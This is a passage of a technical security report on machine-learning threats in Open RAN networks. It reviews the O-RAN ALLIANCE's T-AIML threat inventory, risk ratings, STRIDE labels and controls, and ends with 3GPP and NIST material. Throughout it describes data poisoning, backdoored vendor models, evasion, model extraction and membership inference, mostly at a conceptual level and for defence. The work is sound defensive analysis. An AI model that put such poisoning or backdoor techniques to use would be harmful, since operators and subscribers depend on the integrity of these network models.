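The lower part of an Open RAN (radio access network) consists of the radio units on the masts and the computers that process their signals. Above them are two controllers, each called a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). The near-real-time RIC makes decisions in about ten milliseconds to one second, using small programs called xApps. The non-real-time RIC handles everything slower and runs rApps. An operator can buy xApps and rApps from vendors other than the controller's supplier. The non-real-time RIC is part of the management layer, called Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), which the operator uses to configure, monitor and update the network.

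Three interfaces carry most of the data that the models need. O1 links the management layer to the rest of the network, A1 links the two RICs, and E2 links the near-real-time RIC to the computers that process the radio signals. Suppose an operator wants to spread phones more evenly over the cells around a football stadium:

1. Counters and status reports travel over O1 to the management layer, where a vendor's program trains a model to predict how busy each cell will be.
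2. The operator installs the trained model in an xApp.
3. During a match, the xApp receives fresh measurements over E2 and predicts the load. The near-real-time RIC then sends back a control message that moves some phones to a quieter cell.
4. An rApp compares the outcome with the operator's goals and sends a revised policy over A1. It can add "enrichment information" from outside the network, such as the match calendar.

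A radio unit has data from only its own cell, while the near-real-time RIC has data from many cells and can react within a second. The management layer is slower, but it has data from the whole network and enough time to train a model. This makes the two RICs good places to run models and good targets for attack. An attacker who misleads one xApp can affect every cell around the stadium without touching the radio equipment. In its annual security update, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) warns that compromised xApps and rApps can leak data and degrade or deny service.

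### Assets, roles and assumptions

The O-RAN ALLIANCE bases its method on ISO 27005, a standard for managing information security risks. Analysts first identify the people involved, the assumptions, the assets, the threats and the vulnerabilities. They then rate each risk. The last step is to decide whether to reduce the risk with a control, avoid it by stopping the activity, share it through outsourcing or insurance, or accept it.

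The asset list has 102 identifiers, 40 for data and 62 for components and interfaces. For each asset, the Alliance marks whether it needs protection at rest or in transit and which of five properties to protect. Three of these are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The others are authenticity, which means that the asset is verifiably genuine, and protection against replay, in which an attacker sends an old message again. These are the main assets specific to machine learning:

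| Asset | Content | When to protect it | Properties to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET-D-25 | Training and test data with labels | At rest | Confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity |
| | | In transit | Confidentiality, integrity, replay, authenticity |
| ASSET-D-26 | Trained model, with its parameters and inference algorithm | At rest | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
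| ASSET-D-27 | Prediction results | Not marked | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| ASSET-D-28 | Behaviour of the whole system, including retraining | At runtime | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| ASSET-D-40 | Untrained model and its learning algorithm | At rest and in transit | Integrity, availability |
| ASSET-C-12 | Training hosts, xApps and rApps that use models | At rest | Integrity, availability, authenticity |

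In its asset list, the Alliance marks untrained models for protection in transit but not trained ones, although a trained model often has to be sent from the training host to the app that uses it. This contradicts the threat inventory, where 12 of the 37 machine-learning entries concern weaknesses in model transfer. An engineer who derived requirements from the asset list alone would miss a route that the Alliance considers open to attack.

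The list of roles also includes nobody responsible for training data or labels, although it ranges from the network operator and the hardware vendor to the administrator who manages certificates. ETSI's baseline gives this job to the data custodian. Around the stadium, the operator would supply the measurements and the xApp vendor would train the model, and each could assume that the other had checked the data.

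The Alliance also assumes that administrators, integrators and operators are trustworthy and well trained. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis, which lists insiders as one of six types of attacker and includes a threat, T-SMO-11, in which an insider poisons training data. It is also hard to reconcile with the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security update, which reports that successful attacks on telecom networks by malicious insiders rose in 2024.

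### How the Alliance rates a risk

The O-RAN ALLIANCE rates severity and likelihood as low, medium or high, converts the ratings to 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies them:

| | Likelihood low (1) | Likelihood medium (2) | Likelihood high (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity high (3) | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |
| Severity medium (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
| Severity low (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |

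Severity depends on the harm to privacy, confidentiality, integrity or availability. For integrity, severity is low if the effect on the system's behaviour is minor or unnoticeable, medium if some functions change, and high if normal functioning changes completely. Some threats have extra criteria, such as the number of radio units affected. Likelihood depends on, among other things, how many interfaces are exposed and how much access the attacker needs. It is high if the attacker can launch the attack from the internet, medium if the attack requires direct access to the target, and low if it requires administrator rights.

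Suppose somebody poisons the stadium model. This takes direct access to the training database, so the likelihood is medium. If a few phones end up in a slightly busier cell, the severity is low and the risk is 1 × 2 = 2, which is low. If the xApp crowds most phones into one cell and service around the stadium collapses, the severity is high and the risk is 3 × 2 = 6, which is high. The attack is the same in both cases, so the rating depends mostly on how much the operator lets the model decide by itself.

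The Alliance acknowledges that severity varies strongly with the use case and the deployment. It therefore rates an attack on the network's master clock (T-SPLANE-01) separately for five layouts, with results from low to high. An operator could do the same for models, with one rating for a model that advises an engineer and another for a model that moves phones between cells without an engineer's approval.

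The ratings also depend on which requirements the catalogue already contains. One factor, which the Alliance calls "adverse impacts", is high if no O-RAN requirement addresses the threat yet, medium if the existing requirements protect only against outsiders, and low if they protect against insiders as well. The Alliance uses this factor to rate the likelihood of most kinds of threat and the severity of some. A rating can therefore fall when the Alliance publishes a new requirement, even if no operator has implemented it. For wiretapping on the link that manages the radio units (T-MPLANE-01), the Alliance rates severity as medium and likelihood as low, which makes the risk low, "provided that" operators encrypt the link with the TLS protocol. If an operator leaves encryption off and the likelihood rises to medium, the score doubles from 2 to 4 and the risk becomes medium. Anyone who reuses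 the ratings should first check the assumptions column.

The Alliance does not always follow its own rules for likelihood. It assumes a zero-trust network, in which an attacker may already be inside, so it says the likelihood should be at least medium. But it gives several threats a low likelihood, including unauthorised access to the radio units' cables and ports to read data (T-FRHAUL-02). Applying the minimum would raise that risk from medium to high. The method is good enough for deciding what to work on first, but its scores are too rough to compare two threats that score similarly.

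### How 39 threats became 37 entries

The machine-learning part of the inventory is recent. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security update, a team in the security group worked through OWASP's 2023 machine-learning list and ENISA's 2021 report during 2024. The update lists ten kinds of attack from these sources, including data poisoning, model stealing and output integrity attacks, and reports that the analysis added 39 new threats. The team then classified the threats with STRIDE and wrote new requirements to address them.

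Version 5.0 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat analysis contains 37 entries with the prefix T-AIML, in 12 families. The detailed descriptions, the inventory table and the tables that link threats to security principles all list the same 37. Two of the families, evasion and energy-latency attacks, aren't among the ten kinds of attack in the update.

The chapter on the management layer has three more entries about machine learning. T-SMO-11 covers poisoning by an insider, T-SMO-12 data and models exchanged with external systems, and T-SMO-31 corrupted data from external sources. Adding them gives 40, so they don't explain the difference either. The Alliance has not said which 39 threats it counted in the update. It may have merged or dropped two before publication, but this is a guess.

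Which edition a reader uses matters much more than the two missing entries. In June 2025 ETSI republished the O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat analysis as TR 104 106, but it used version 3.0, whose chapter on machine-learning threats is about one page long, compared with about nine in version 5.0. A buyer who asks for "the ETSI version" therefore gets a list from before the 2024 work. The counts in this section apply only to version 5.0, not to later editions such as 8.0.

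### Three entries, field by field

Each entry follows a template with seven fields: identifier, title, description, threat type, vulnerabilities, impact type and affected assets. The threat type is a STRIDE category, which determines the impact type. The table compares three entries from the O-RAN ALLIANCE, with shortened descriptions. The full descriptions of the first and third entries leave out the vulnerabilities, as do 26 of the 37, so the table takes them from the inventory.

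| Field | T-AIML-DP-01 | T-AIML-MP-01 | T-AIML-EV-01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Black-box Data Poisoning | Model Parameter Poisoning | Grey-box based Data Evasion |
| Description | An attacker with a compromised data source injects poisoned training data | An attacker with access to a trained model's parameter file alters it | An attacker tampers with the input to a model during inference |
| Threat type | Tampering | Tampering | Tampering |
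| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses in data sources and in the training database | Poor access control, monitoring and logging; no control for poisoning in the model | Weaknesses in input APIs and in the source of the input data |
| Impact type | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| Affected data | D-10, D-25, D-26 | D-26, D-27 | D-10, D-25, D-26 |
| Affected components | C-02, C-11, C-12 | C-12 | C-02, C-11 |

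In T-AIML-DP-01, a "black-box" attacker knows nothing about the algorithm or its settings and needs to know only the inputs and outputs. Around the stadium, somebody who controls a source of measurements could add records in which one cell is always nearly empty, and the model would learn to send phones there. The Alliance lists sensible assets for this threat: the database of the near-real-time RIC (D-10), the training data (D-25), the trained model (D-26), the software of both RICs (C-02 and C-11) and the components that use models (C-12). The vulnerability field is of little use because its entry, "Vulnerabilities in data sources", doesn't name a specific weakness for an engineer to look for, such as a source that sends data without authentication.

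T-AIML-MP-01 is the best of the three entries because it describes a specific act, altering a parameter file, and the Alliance names four weaknesses, each with a reference to OWASP or ENISA. An engineer can turn most of them directly into controls, for example by restricting write access to the file and logging every change. The entry also includes the attacker's target, the prediction results (D-27).

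The Alliance uses the identifier ASSET-C-12 for both machine-learning components and physical network equipment. A person will guess the right one from context, but a program that builds traceability links from the identifiers may connect the poisoned model to a piece of hardware. The inventory row for T-AIML-MP-04, on control of a model's parameters, mistakenly lists ASSET-D-12, which is information about the cloud platform, where the full entry has ASSET-C-12.

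T-AIML-EV-01 is the weakest entry. Its description treats the model, its parameters and its gradient as inputs that the attacker could change, but evasion does not change the model. The asset list also includes the training data and the trained model, neither of which evasion alters. It omits the prediction results, which evasion does alter, so an engineer who searched by asset identifier for threats to the prediction results would miss the only evasion entry.

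### What the labels say about STRIDE

Of the 37 entries, the O-RAN ALLIANCE labels 24 as tampering, 17 as information disclosure and three as denial of service. Seven entries have two labels, so the counts total 44. None is labelled as spoofing, repudiation or elevation of privilege.

| Family | Prefix | Entries | Tampering | Information disclosure | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | IM | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
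| Data poisoning | DP | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Membership inference | MEI | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Model stealing | ME | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Model inversion | MOI | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI supply chain | SC | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Output integrity | OI | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model poisoning | MP | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model skewing | MS | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer learning | TL | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy-latency | EL | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
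| Evasion | EV | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 37 | 24 | 17 | 3 |

The three STRIDE categories the Alliance uses for machine learning correspond to integrity, confidentiality and availability, so STRIDE added little to these three basic security properties. One explanation is that someone attacking a model wants a wrong answer, a secret or an outage, and usually does not need a false identity to get it.

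Some descriptions suggest that the Alliance also left out labels that apply. In T-AIML-SC-02, attackers insert malicious code into a model and may gain control of the target system. That is normally elevation of privilege, but the Alliance labelled the threat only as tampering and information disclosure. T-AIML-MP-04 includes malicious updates in federated learning, and an attacker who poses as a participating site to send them is spoofing. T-AIML-IM-3 is deliberate mislabelling of data, which allows repudiation if the system keeps no record of who set each data label. Both model-skewing entries mention service disruptions, but neither has the label denial of service.

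Other chapters of the Alliance's analysis cover identity and access rights for the platforms on which the models run. T-SMO-04, for instance, is spoofing through weak authentication inside the management layer, and T-SMO-05 is elevation of privilege through weak authorisation. This division avoids some repetition, but if a supplier builds a checklist from the T-AIML entries alone, it will include no threat labelled as false identity.

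Classifying a threat as "tampering" also does little to help an engineer choose a control. In T-AIML-MP-01, somebody alters a stored file, and a hash would reveal the change. In T-AIML-IM-3, the person who sets the false label may be authorised to set labels, in which case every integrity check passes. In T-AIML-ME-03, the attacker studies a stolen copy of a model to prepare misleading inputs for the original. These attacks have the same threat type and impact type, but each needs a different defence. STRIDE still helps engineers look for missing threats, but it is a poor guide to choosing controls for machine learning.

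### Overlaps, and the case for keeping them

Eight of the 37 entries describe altered training data or labels. They are T-AIML-IM-1 and IM-3, the three data poisoning entries, SC-01 on the supply chain, MS-01 on model skewing, and TL-01 on transfer learning, in which developers adapt an existing model to a new task. If the stadium attacker inserts false measurements into the training database, an analyst could correctly file this under training data control (IM-1), data poisoning (DP-01) or model skewing (MS-01).

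Part of the overlap arises because the O-RAN ALLIANCE sorts threats by several criteria at once. It splits data poisoning by how much the attacker knows. For membership inference, it has one entry for the attacker's knowledge, one for the technique and one for the target. An attacker without inside knowledge who uses the model's confidence scores to find out whether one subscriber was in the training data fits all three. The Alliance also took "training data control", "testing data control" and "model control" from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, where they are capabilities that an attacker may have. It lists them as threats, next to the attacks that depend on them.

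Other entries describe consequences. Under model stealing, T-AIML-ME-01 is intellectual property theft and T-AIML-ME-02 is data privacy violations, but the attacker obtains the model in both. T-AIML-OI-02, "Subscriber QoE Change" (quality of experience), describes some subscribers receiving unfair treatment after somebody manipulates a model's output. A control can't act on the unfair treatment directly, so it has to stop the manipulation.

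Evasion has the opposite problem, because its family has one entry, for an attacker with partial knowledge of the model, while related entries appear in other families. T-AIML-IM-2 covers disturbed inputs at deployment, ME-03 covers inputs prepared with a stolen model, and TL-03 covers inputs that mislead both an original model and its adapted copy. Someone who reads only the chapter on evasion could conclude that the Alliance had hardly considered it.

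Some of this duplication is justified. Among the poisoning entries, a dataset supplier has to act on SC-01, the operator of the training database on DP-01, and the developer of the original model on TL-01. If the Alliance merged them, each company could assume that the threat was somebody else's responsibility. Listing consequences separately also helps analysts rate them, since the loss of a trade secret and the exposure of personal data can differ in severity. Engineers who know an attack by its OWASP name can look it up that way. Reviewing a duplicate takes an analyst a few minutes, which is a minor burden compared with missing a threat that may bring down the operator's network.

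The Alliance marks which of its security principles help against each threat, but the marked principles differ between the duplicate entries. For training data control (IM-1), it marks secure storage but not continuous testing, logging and monitoring. For black-box data poisoning (DP-01), it marks monitoring but not secure storage, and for model skewing (MS-01) it marks both. A supplier protecting the same training database against the same false measurements therefore gets different guidance from each entry.

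Overlaps also distort coverage percentages. A catalogue with one control for altered training data would cover eight of 37 entries, or 22 percent, while a catalogue with one control for evasion would cover a single entry, or less than 3 percent. These percentages don't measure how likely or harmful each attack is. Before calculating them, an analyst should group the entries by what the attacker does and keep the original identifiers as references. The simplest improvement the Alliance could make would be to name one main entry for each attack and have the variants refer to it.

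### An analysis that starts from use cases

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)*, Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022) first identified what operators use models for and where training and inference take place. They then defined possible attackers by their capabilities and goals before listing the threats. In the Alliance's inventory, by contrast, every T-AIML entry has "All" under attackers. Even white-box poisoning, which requires full knowledge of the algorithm, is therefore listed as open to "script kiddies", the Alliance's term for attackers without deep technical expertise.

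Habler and colleagues also demonstrated an attack on a traffic-steering model and proposed a method and a tool for assessing the risk of one use case at a time. Such an assessment suits the stadium operator better than a general rating, because the operator knows what its xApp is allowed to do and who can reach its data. The Alliance's inventory is more useful to catalogue writers, who need stable identifiers to attach requirements and tests to.

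## Meeting machine-learning threats with ordinary software controls

An intruder needs the same access to overwrite a model's parameter file as to overwrite a price list, and the same controls stop both attacks. Many of the 37 machine-learning entries in the Open RAN inventory involve this kind of intrusion. Others require no intrusion, so an engineer has to distinguish between the two before relying on controls written for ordinary software.

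### From threat to control in Open RAN

The O-RAN ALLIANCE traces threats to requirements across two documents. The threat analysis links each threat to some of the 17 security principles, which are short recommendations such as "Access Control" or "Secure Update". An annex to the requirements specification links these principles to requirements. Most clauses in the specification list the requirements for a component or interface, followed by the matching controls.

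The O-RAN ALLIANCE marks 11 principles for T-AIML-MP-01, the threat of an altered parameter file. One of them, "Secure Update", should lead an engineer to the requirements for application packages. As with the radio unit's updates, the vendor signs the application and the management layer (SMO) validates the signature.

The first link exists for all 37 entries, but many of the marks tell an engineer very little.

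| Security principle | Entries marked, of 37 |
|---|---|
| Mutual authentication; access control; isolation | 37 each |
| Cryptography and key management | 36 |
| Recovery and backup | 35 |
| Continuous testing, logging and monitoring; secure cloud computing | 34 each |
| Security assurance | 32 |
| Secure update | 31 |
| Secure boot | 27 |
| Privacy | 15 |
| Secure storage | 14 |
| Open-source components | 6 |
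| Identity management in the cloud platform | 2 |
| Trusted communication; physical security; robustness | 0 each |

A principle that applies to every entry can't help anyone choose between controls. Access control is marked as a control for model inversion through ordinary queries. It helps a little because it limits who may send queries, but it doesn't stop an attack by a customer who is entitled to send them.

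Some of the gaps look like mistakes. The principle on open-source components requires a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product, yet the entry on third-party libraries (T-AIML-SC-06) has no mark for that principle. The entry titled "Data Privacy Violations" has no mark for privacy, and the one on hardware tampering has none for physical security. In secure boot, each piece of code checks the signature of the next before running it. Secure boot has a mark for membership inference, where the attacker alters nothing, but none for the four model-poisoning entries, where somebody alters the parameters or the code. Trusted communication has no marks at all, although 12 entries describe weaknesses in model transfer.

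The robustness row is empty for a different reason. The O-RAN ALLIANCE defines robustness in terms of reliable hardware, radio jamming and denial of service. Neither this principle nor any other covers a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone disturbs its inputs.

For the machine-learning entries, the vulnerability field is usually a better guide to controls than the principles, at least where the Alliance filled it in carefully. For example, the Alliance lists "Lack of code integrity checking" for a poisoned inference algorithm (T-AIML-MP-02), which directly suggests a signature check. An engineer can then use the table of principles to look for missed controls.

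### The edition trap

The next step, from principle to requirement, depends on which edition the engineer uses. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), numbered TS 104 104 V9.1.0, is a copy of the Alliance's version 9.01. Its table of contents lists no clause on machine learning. It lists clauses on the two controllers and their applications, every interface, package protection, bills of materials, logs, certificates and APIs. Three clauses have "robustness" in their titles, but they concern transport protocols, floods of traffic, and operating systems and applications. A reader who searches for that word could wrongly conclude that the document covers adversarial inputs.

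When ETSI published this copy in June 2025, it was already out of date on machine learning. The O-RAN ALLIANCE had added its machine-learning requirements during 2024, and it reported in March 2025 that its own current edition in February was already version 11.0. A buyer who specifies "TS 104 104 V9.1.0" in a contract gets requirements for signed packages and encrypted interfaces, but none that mention machine-learning models.

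Mixing editions makes the problem worse. An engineer could take the threats from version 5.0 of the analysis, because it has the 37 entries, and the requirements from ETSI's copy, because a tender cites it. The engineer could then trace a threat such as model inversion to a principle such as privacy, but not to a requirement, because ETSI's copy has none for models. A later edition of the Alliance's catalogue has requirements that may fill this apparent gap.

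Even the O-RAN ALLIANCE's own editions differ. The March 2025 summary of version 11.0 has eight items under "AI/ML Security", and the February 2026 summary of version 14.0 has 14. The six additions are model distillation, retraining, ensembles of several models, explainable models, the hiding of energy and timing patterns, and "robust AI/ML models". One item also changed by a single character, from "A1 authentication and authorization", where A1 is the interface between the two controllers, to "AI authentication and authorization". One is probably a typing error, but the two wordings are different requirements, so an engineer should check the full specification before writing a test.

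Version 14.0 may not be the latest either. The Alliance updated its security documents three times in 2024, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) announced a further batch. A traceability record should therefore give the version of both documents, and the engineer should recheck the links whenever either changes.

### A sorting rule for the threats

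Ordinary software controls can stop or at least record an attack that has to cross a boundary where the system decides whether to allow something, such as a login, file permission, network filter or signature check. They don't block an attack carried out through inputs and outputs that the system is meant to accept, because the system permits each step.

The table applies the rule to six entries, using the stadium network, whose xApp spreads phones over the cells around a football ground.

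| Entry | What the attacker does | Boundary crossed? | What ordinary controls leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-AIML-MP-01, model parameter poisoning | Overwrites the parameter file | Yes, write access to the store | An authorised person who alters the file before signing it |
| T-AIML-SC-05, insecure maintenance APIs | Installs a model through an unprotected maintenance API | Yes, or it should be | Little, if the operator closes the API to outsiders |
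| T-AIML-MOI-01, black-box model inversion | Sends permitted queries and reconstructs training data from the answers | No | Nearly all of it |
| T-AIML-EV-01, evasion | Changes the measurements the xApp receives | Depends on where | False measurements from a genuine phone |
| T-AIML-EL-03, denial of service through costly inputs | Sends permitted inputs that take very long to compute | No | Slower service for some users |
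| T-AIML-DP-01, black-box data poisoning | Sends poisoned records from a compromised source | Yes, but the source's own | Poisoned records that arrive with valid credentials |

The first three entries follow the rule easily. T-AIML-MP-01 and SC-05 are ordinary intrusions that target a model. In T-AIML-MOI-01, the attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters or architecture and only refines each input based on the previous answer, which looks like normal use from outside.

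Evasion attacks take two forms. In the first, an attacker on the link between the base station and the controller rewrites reports in transit, and encryption with an integrity check defeats the attack. In the second, an attacker makes their own phone report a poor connection when it has a good one. Encryption doesn't help here, because the report comes from a legitimate subscriber and is false before it is sent. The Alliance uses one identifier, T-AIML-EV-01, for both forms, so an engineer who records only "IPsec" against it has addressed only the first.

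T-AIML-EL-03 is a counterexample to the rule that ordinary controls are useless against an attacker who uses only permitted inputs. A time limit on each computation and a quota for each sender work quite well against it, because the harm can be measured without knowing the right answer. Software can detect that a prediction has taken two seconds instead of ten milliseconds, but it needs something to compare a prediction with to detect that it is wrong. The rule therefore needs an exception for attacks that do their damage by using up resources.

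Poisoned data from a compromised source is the hardest of the six to sort. Suppose the operator buys the match calendar from a sports data company and somebody breaks into that company's server. The attacker has crossed a boundary that the operator doesn't control. The O-RAN ALLIANCE describes the same difficulty in T-SMO-31, where the owner of an external data source fails to protect it. The false calendar passes the operator's checks because it does come from the right company and nobody changed it on the way.

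In practice, the operator can treat such a threat as two. The data company is responsible for preventing the break-in, though the operator can ask for access control, logs and prompt notice of incidents in the contract. The operator is responsible for dealing with bad data that arrives, which ordinary controls can limit but not prevent. If the training database records the source of each row, the operator can delete everything from the affected source and retrain. If no source may supply more than 2 percent of the rows, a single compromised source can poison at most 2 percent. That may still be enough to plant a backdoor, so the remaining risk needs controls designed for models.

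Whether ordinary controls can stop T-AIML-SC-03, in which a vendor delivers a model with a backdoor, also depends on whose boundary is considered. If an outsider broke into the vendor's training system, the vendor could have stopped the attack with ordinary controls, but the operator, who receives a correctly signed file, could not. A coverage record should therefore name the company that applies the control, as well as the threat and the control, to make this difference visible.

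### The controls that carry over

Where the rule allows ordinary software controls, seven of them address most of the threats. Each needs some adaptation because it was written for programs, which change when a developer releases a new version. Models also change when someone retrains them.

**Access control.** The Alliance requires least-privilege authorisation for APIs, and OAuth 2.0 on most of the interfaces above the radio equipment. Under OAuth 2.0, a program presents a token that specifies what it may do. For a model, the engineer has to divide permissions more finely than "read" and "write", because querying the model, reading its parameters, adding training data, setting labels and approving a retrained version are separate acts. The stadium xApp, for example, needs fresh measurements but not write access to the training database. Restricting who can read the training data also makes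 a later poisoning attack less precise, because in T-AIML-DP-02 the attacker queries the training database to learn about the algorithm and then designs the poison to suit it.

A vendor's signature covers the application package as delivered, so if the operator retrains the model on local data, the new parameter file no longer matches it. The operator can skip the check, which defeats its purpose, or sign the new file with its own key after somebody has approved it. A useful signature also covers a short record of the parameter hash, the training data version, the code and the test results. The machine should check the signature every time it loads the model, because an intruder may replace the file after installation. The check has to come before the file is opened, because some model file formats can run code when loaded.

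**Encryption.** The O-RAN ALLIANCE specifies TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, for the A1 and O1 interfaces, and IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates each network packet, for E2. The models' training data and live measurements travel over these links, so they are protected without any adaptation. However, the Alliance leaves MACsec encryption optional on the link between the radio units and the computers that process their signals. Port-based access control on that link checks the device that plugs in but, as the Alliance points out, does not establish the authenticity of the data the device then sends. Encryption also has to cover stored parameter files, including backups, which people tend to forget.

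Open RAN components must log security events with a time stamp and the identity of the component. When a model makes a wrong decision, investigators also need to know which version was running, what inputs it received, what it output and what the network did as a result. Storing every input gets expensive. In a test network with only ten phones, the E2 link carried an average of 3.5 megabits per second, or about 38 gigabytes a day. An operator could keep full inputs for a few days and summaries for longer. These logs contain subscribers' data, and if the operator retrains the model on them, anyone who can edit them can poison it.

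The Alliance requires input validation for APIs and, since 2024, for the near-real-time controller's E2 link. The usual checks cover format and range, such as whether a signal strength is a number within physical limits. For a model, engineers can also check how quickly a value changes and whether two sources agree. If a cell reports no traffic while neighbouring cells are overloaded, the xApp can ignore the report. An attacker who keeps the false values plausible will pass all of these checks. Validating the model's output is often more useful. T-AIML-OI-01 describes outputs that are wrong or out of range, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject an instruction to move every phone to one cell, whatever its cause.

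With every delivery, an Open RAN vendor must supply a signed software bill of materials, a list of components that lets an operator find out within minutes whether a newly discovered flaw affects its network. For a model, the list should also name the pre-trained model it started from, the training datasets and the libraries, each with a version and a hash. Although the list can't show what a model learned, it lets the operator find every xApp built on a pre-trained model if researchers later discover a backdoor in it.

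A rate limit on queries makes model extraction slower and easier to notice. It works well for the compressor maker that sells fault predictions online, because an honest customer needs few predictions, but poorly for an xApp that requests one every 250 milliseconds. The limit would have to allow the xApp's 345,600 queries a day, and at that rate an attacker who needs 1,000 queries to construct an evasion finishes in just over four minutes. The limit should apply per customer rather than per account, or an attacker can avoid it by opening more accounts. Rate limits do little against membership inference at any setting, since testing one record may take a single query.

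These controls also support each other. Without access control, an intruder can delete the logs that the operator needs to tell which data source to remove after a poisoning attack.

### What the controls cost and achieve in an experiment

Engineers sometimes object that encryption is too slow for a controller that must act within milliseconds. In *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how encryption affected the performance of the E2 link in an emulated network. They first ran the link without protection, then added IPsec with several encryption algorithms.

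Encryption added a negligible delay: at most 50 microseconds of processing for every packet size tested, or 0.5% of the 10 milliseconds that the fastest control loop allows. It also made each packet at least 57 bytes larger. This matters most for small packets, such as an acknowledgement that grew from 62 bytes to 138.

The real cost was processor time, which limited how much data the base station could encrypt:

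| Encryption algorithm | Maximum throughput, megabits per second |
|---|---|
| AES-CBC | 505 (128-bit key), 512 (256-bit key) |
| AES-CCM | 573 |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | 989 |
| AES-GCM | 1,370 |

The choice of algorithm changed the result by a factor of more than two and a half. Key length made almost no difference, so Groen and colleagues recommend the longer key. Ten phones produced only 3.5 megabits per second, so even the slowest algorithm could handle reports from over 1,400 phones if traffic grew in proportion. A busy site on weak hardware could still run out of capacity. Sending reports every 333 milliseconds instead of 250 reduced the traffic by about a quarter, to 2.6 megabits per second, but a model then works with slightly older measurements.

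Performance is therefore a poor reason to leave E2 unencrypted. But the experiment measured encryption's effect on performance, not on attacks, and encryption can only stop attacks on the link.

In another experiment, Groen and colleagues tested attacks that encryption would not stop if the false data came from the source. An xApp used a model trained by trial and error to manage three network slices, for fast broadband, urgent messages and large numbers of simple devices. The model divided 50 blocks of radio capacity among the slices and chose one of three scheduling policies, which determine the order in which phones are served. The attacker knew nothing about the model and added random noise to its performance measurements. In half of the setups, the measurements first passed through an autoencoder, a small neural network that discards some of the noise by compressing its input.

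Over 200 runs, more than 95 percent of the model's actions deviated from the intended ones without the autoencoder, and the autoencoder always reduced the number of deviations. The text gives deviation rates of 70 percent for the scheduling policy and 30 percent for the division of capacity, while the conclusion lists reductions of 30 and 70 percent due to the autoencoder. These figures are consistent if the deviation rates describe the protected model, which would mean that the scheduling decision still went wrong in most runs. The mistakes were smaller, however, as the distance between the intended and actual decisions fell by a factor of about two for scheduling and more than 13 for capacity.

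The factor of 13 is more meaningful because blocks of capacity are quantities, so giving a slice two blocks too few does less harm than giving it 20 too few. Scheduling policies are labels numbered 0, 1 and 2, so policy 2 isn't meaningfully twice as far from policy 0 as policy 1 is. Random noise is also a mild test, because an attacker who could try inputs against the model and the autoencoder together would probably do better.

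The paper's conclusion describes this experiment as protection against data poisoning, but the attacker altered live inputs to a trained model, which is evasion. Anyone who copied the paper's label into a coverage table would list the autoencoder as a control for T-AIML-DP-01, although the experiment provides no evidence that it protects training.

An ordinary output check can limit the harm from an attack on the same xApp, though it doesn't detect the attack. The three capacity figures have to add up to 50, so a program can reject 30, 30 and 30, but it would accept 48, 1 and 1. Adding a minimum for each slice, say five blocks, would rule that out too, and the worst remaining answer would be 40, 5 and 5.

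### 3GPP's studies of model access and poisoning

Open RAN builds on the specifications of 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that defines mobile networks, and 3GPP has studied the security of machine learning separately. Its draft technical report TR 33.877 (3GPP, 2022) concerns models in the 5G radio network. The scope covers data collection, training, inference, the resulting actions and the feedback on them, so it includes both collection and feedback, where poisoning can enter. 3GPP lists the security study and the machine-learning framework as separate work items, so designers can settle how data flows before anyone has agreed how to protect it.

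A later draft, 3GPP's *Study on AIML Enablement Service Security* (2025), covers services that help applications use models. Its key issues (3GPP's term for the problems a study aims to solve) include authorisation to use a service and secure access to models. Under the sorting rule, both are boundary questions. A network can check whether an application has permission to fetch a model, using much the same mechanisms as it does for other services. But an authorised application can still extract a model by querying it, and permission checks will not detect that.

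Suppliers cannot conform to either draft. The 2025 text states on its cover that no 3GPP partner has approved it and that nobody should implement it. It is useful as an early indication of what a later specification may require.

### Overlays on the US federal catalogue

NIST's SP 800-53 is particularly easy to adapt because many of its controls contain blanks. Such a control states what an organisation has to do but leaves the organisation to fill in the objects, the frequency or the response. An overlay fills in these blanks for one kind of system and explains how each control applies to it.

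NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposes five overlays for AI. They cover the use of generative AI such as chat assistants, the use and fine-tuning of predictive models, single AI agents, systems of several agents, and the work of AI developers. An organisation would combine them. At a water plant run by a US government agency, for example, the model that monitors the pumps would fall under the overlay for predictive models, and a language model that reads service reports under the one for generative AI. If the language model can also change maintenance records by itself, the overlay for single agents would apply too.

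The control SI-7, on the integrity of software, firmware and information, shows how this works. Its base text tells the organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes, and leaves two blanks: what to check, and what to do when a check fails. For an ordinary pump controller, an engineer might enter the operating system and the control program. For the monitoring model, the list would grow to include:

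- the parameter file;
- the code that prepares sensor readings for the model;
- the alarm threshold, since raising it silences the model without touching a single parameter;
- the stored copy of the training data.

A failed check on a machine-learning model needs a more carefully planned response than one on ordinary software. A computer can refuse to start a word processor that fails a check, but refusing to load the pump model leaves the plant without its alarm. A better entry would have the machine load the last version that passed, warn the control room, and use fixed pressure limits if no good version exists.

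SI-7 also has optional enhancements for systems that need more protection. One sets when the tools run their checks, and the plant could choose every startup, model load and retraining. Another calls for cryptographic methods, such as the signatures a radio unit checks before an update. An assessor can look at the list of files, ask the engineers who is allowed to approve a new model, and alter a copy of the parameter file to see what happens.

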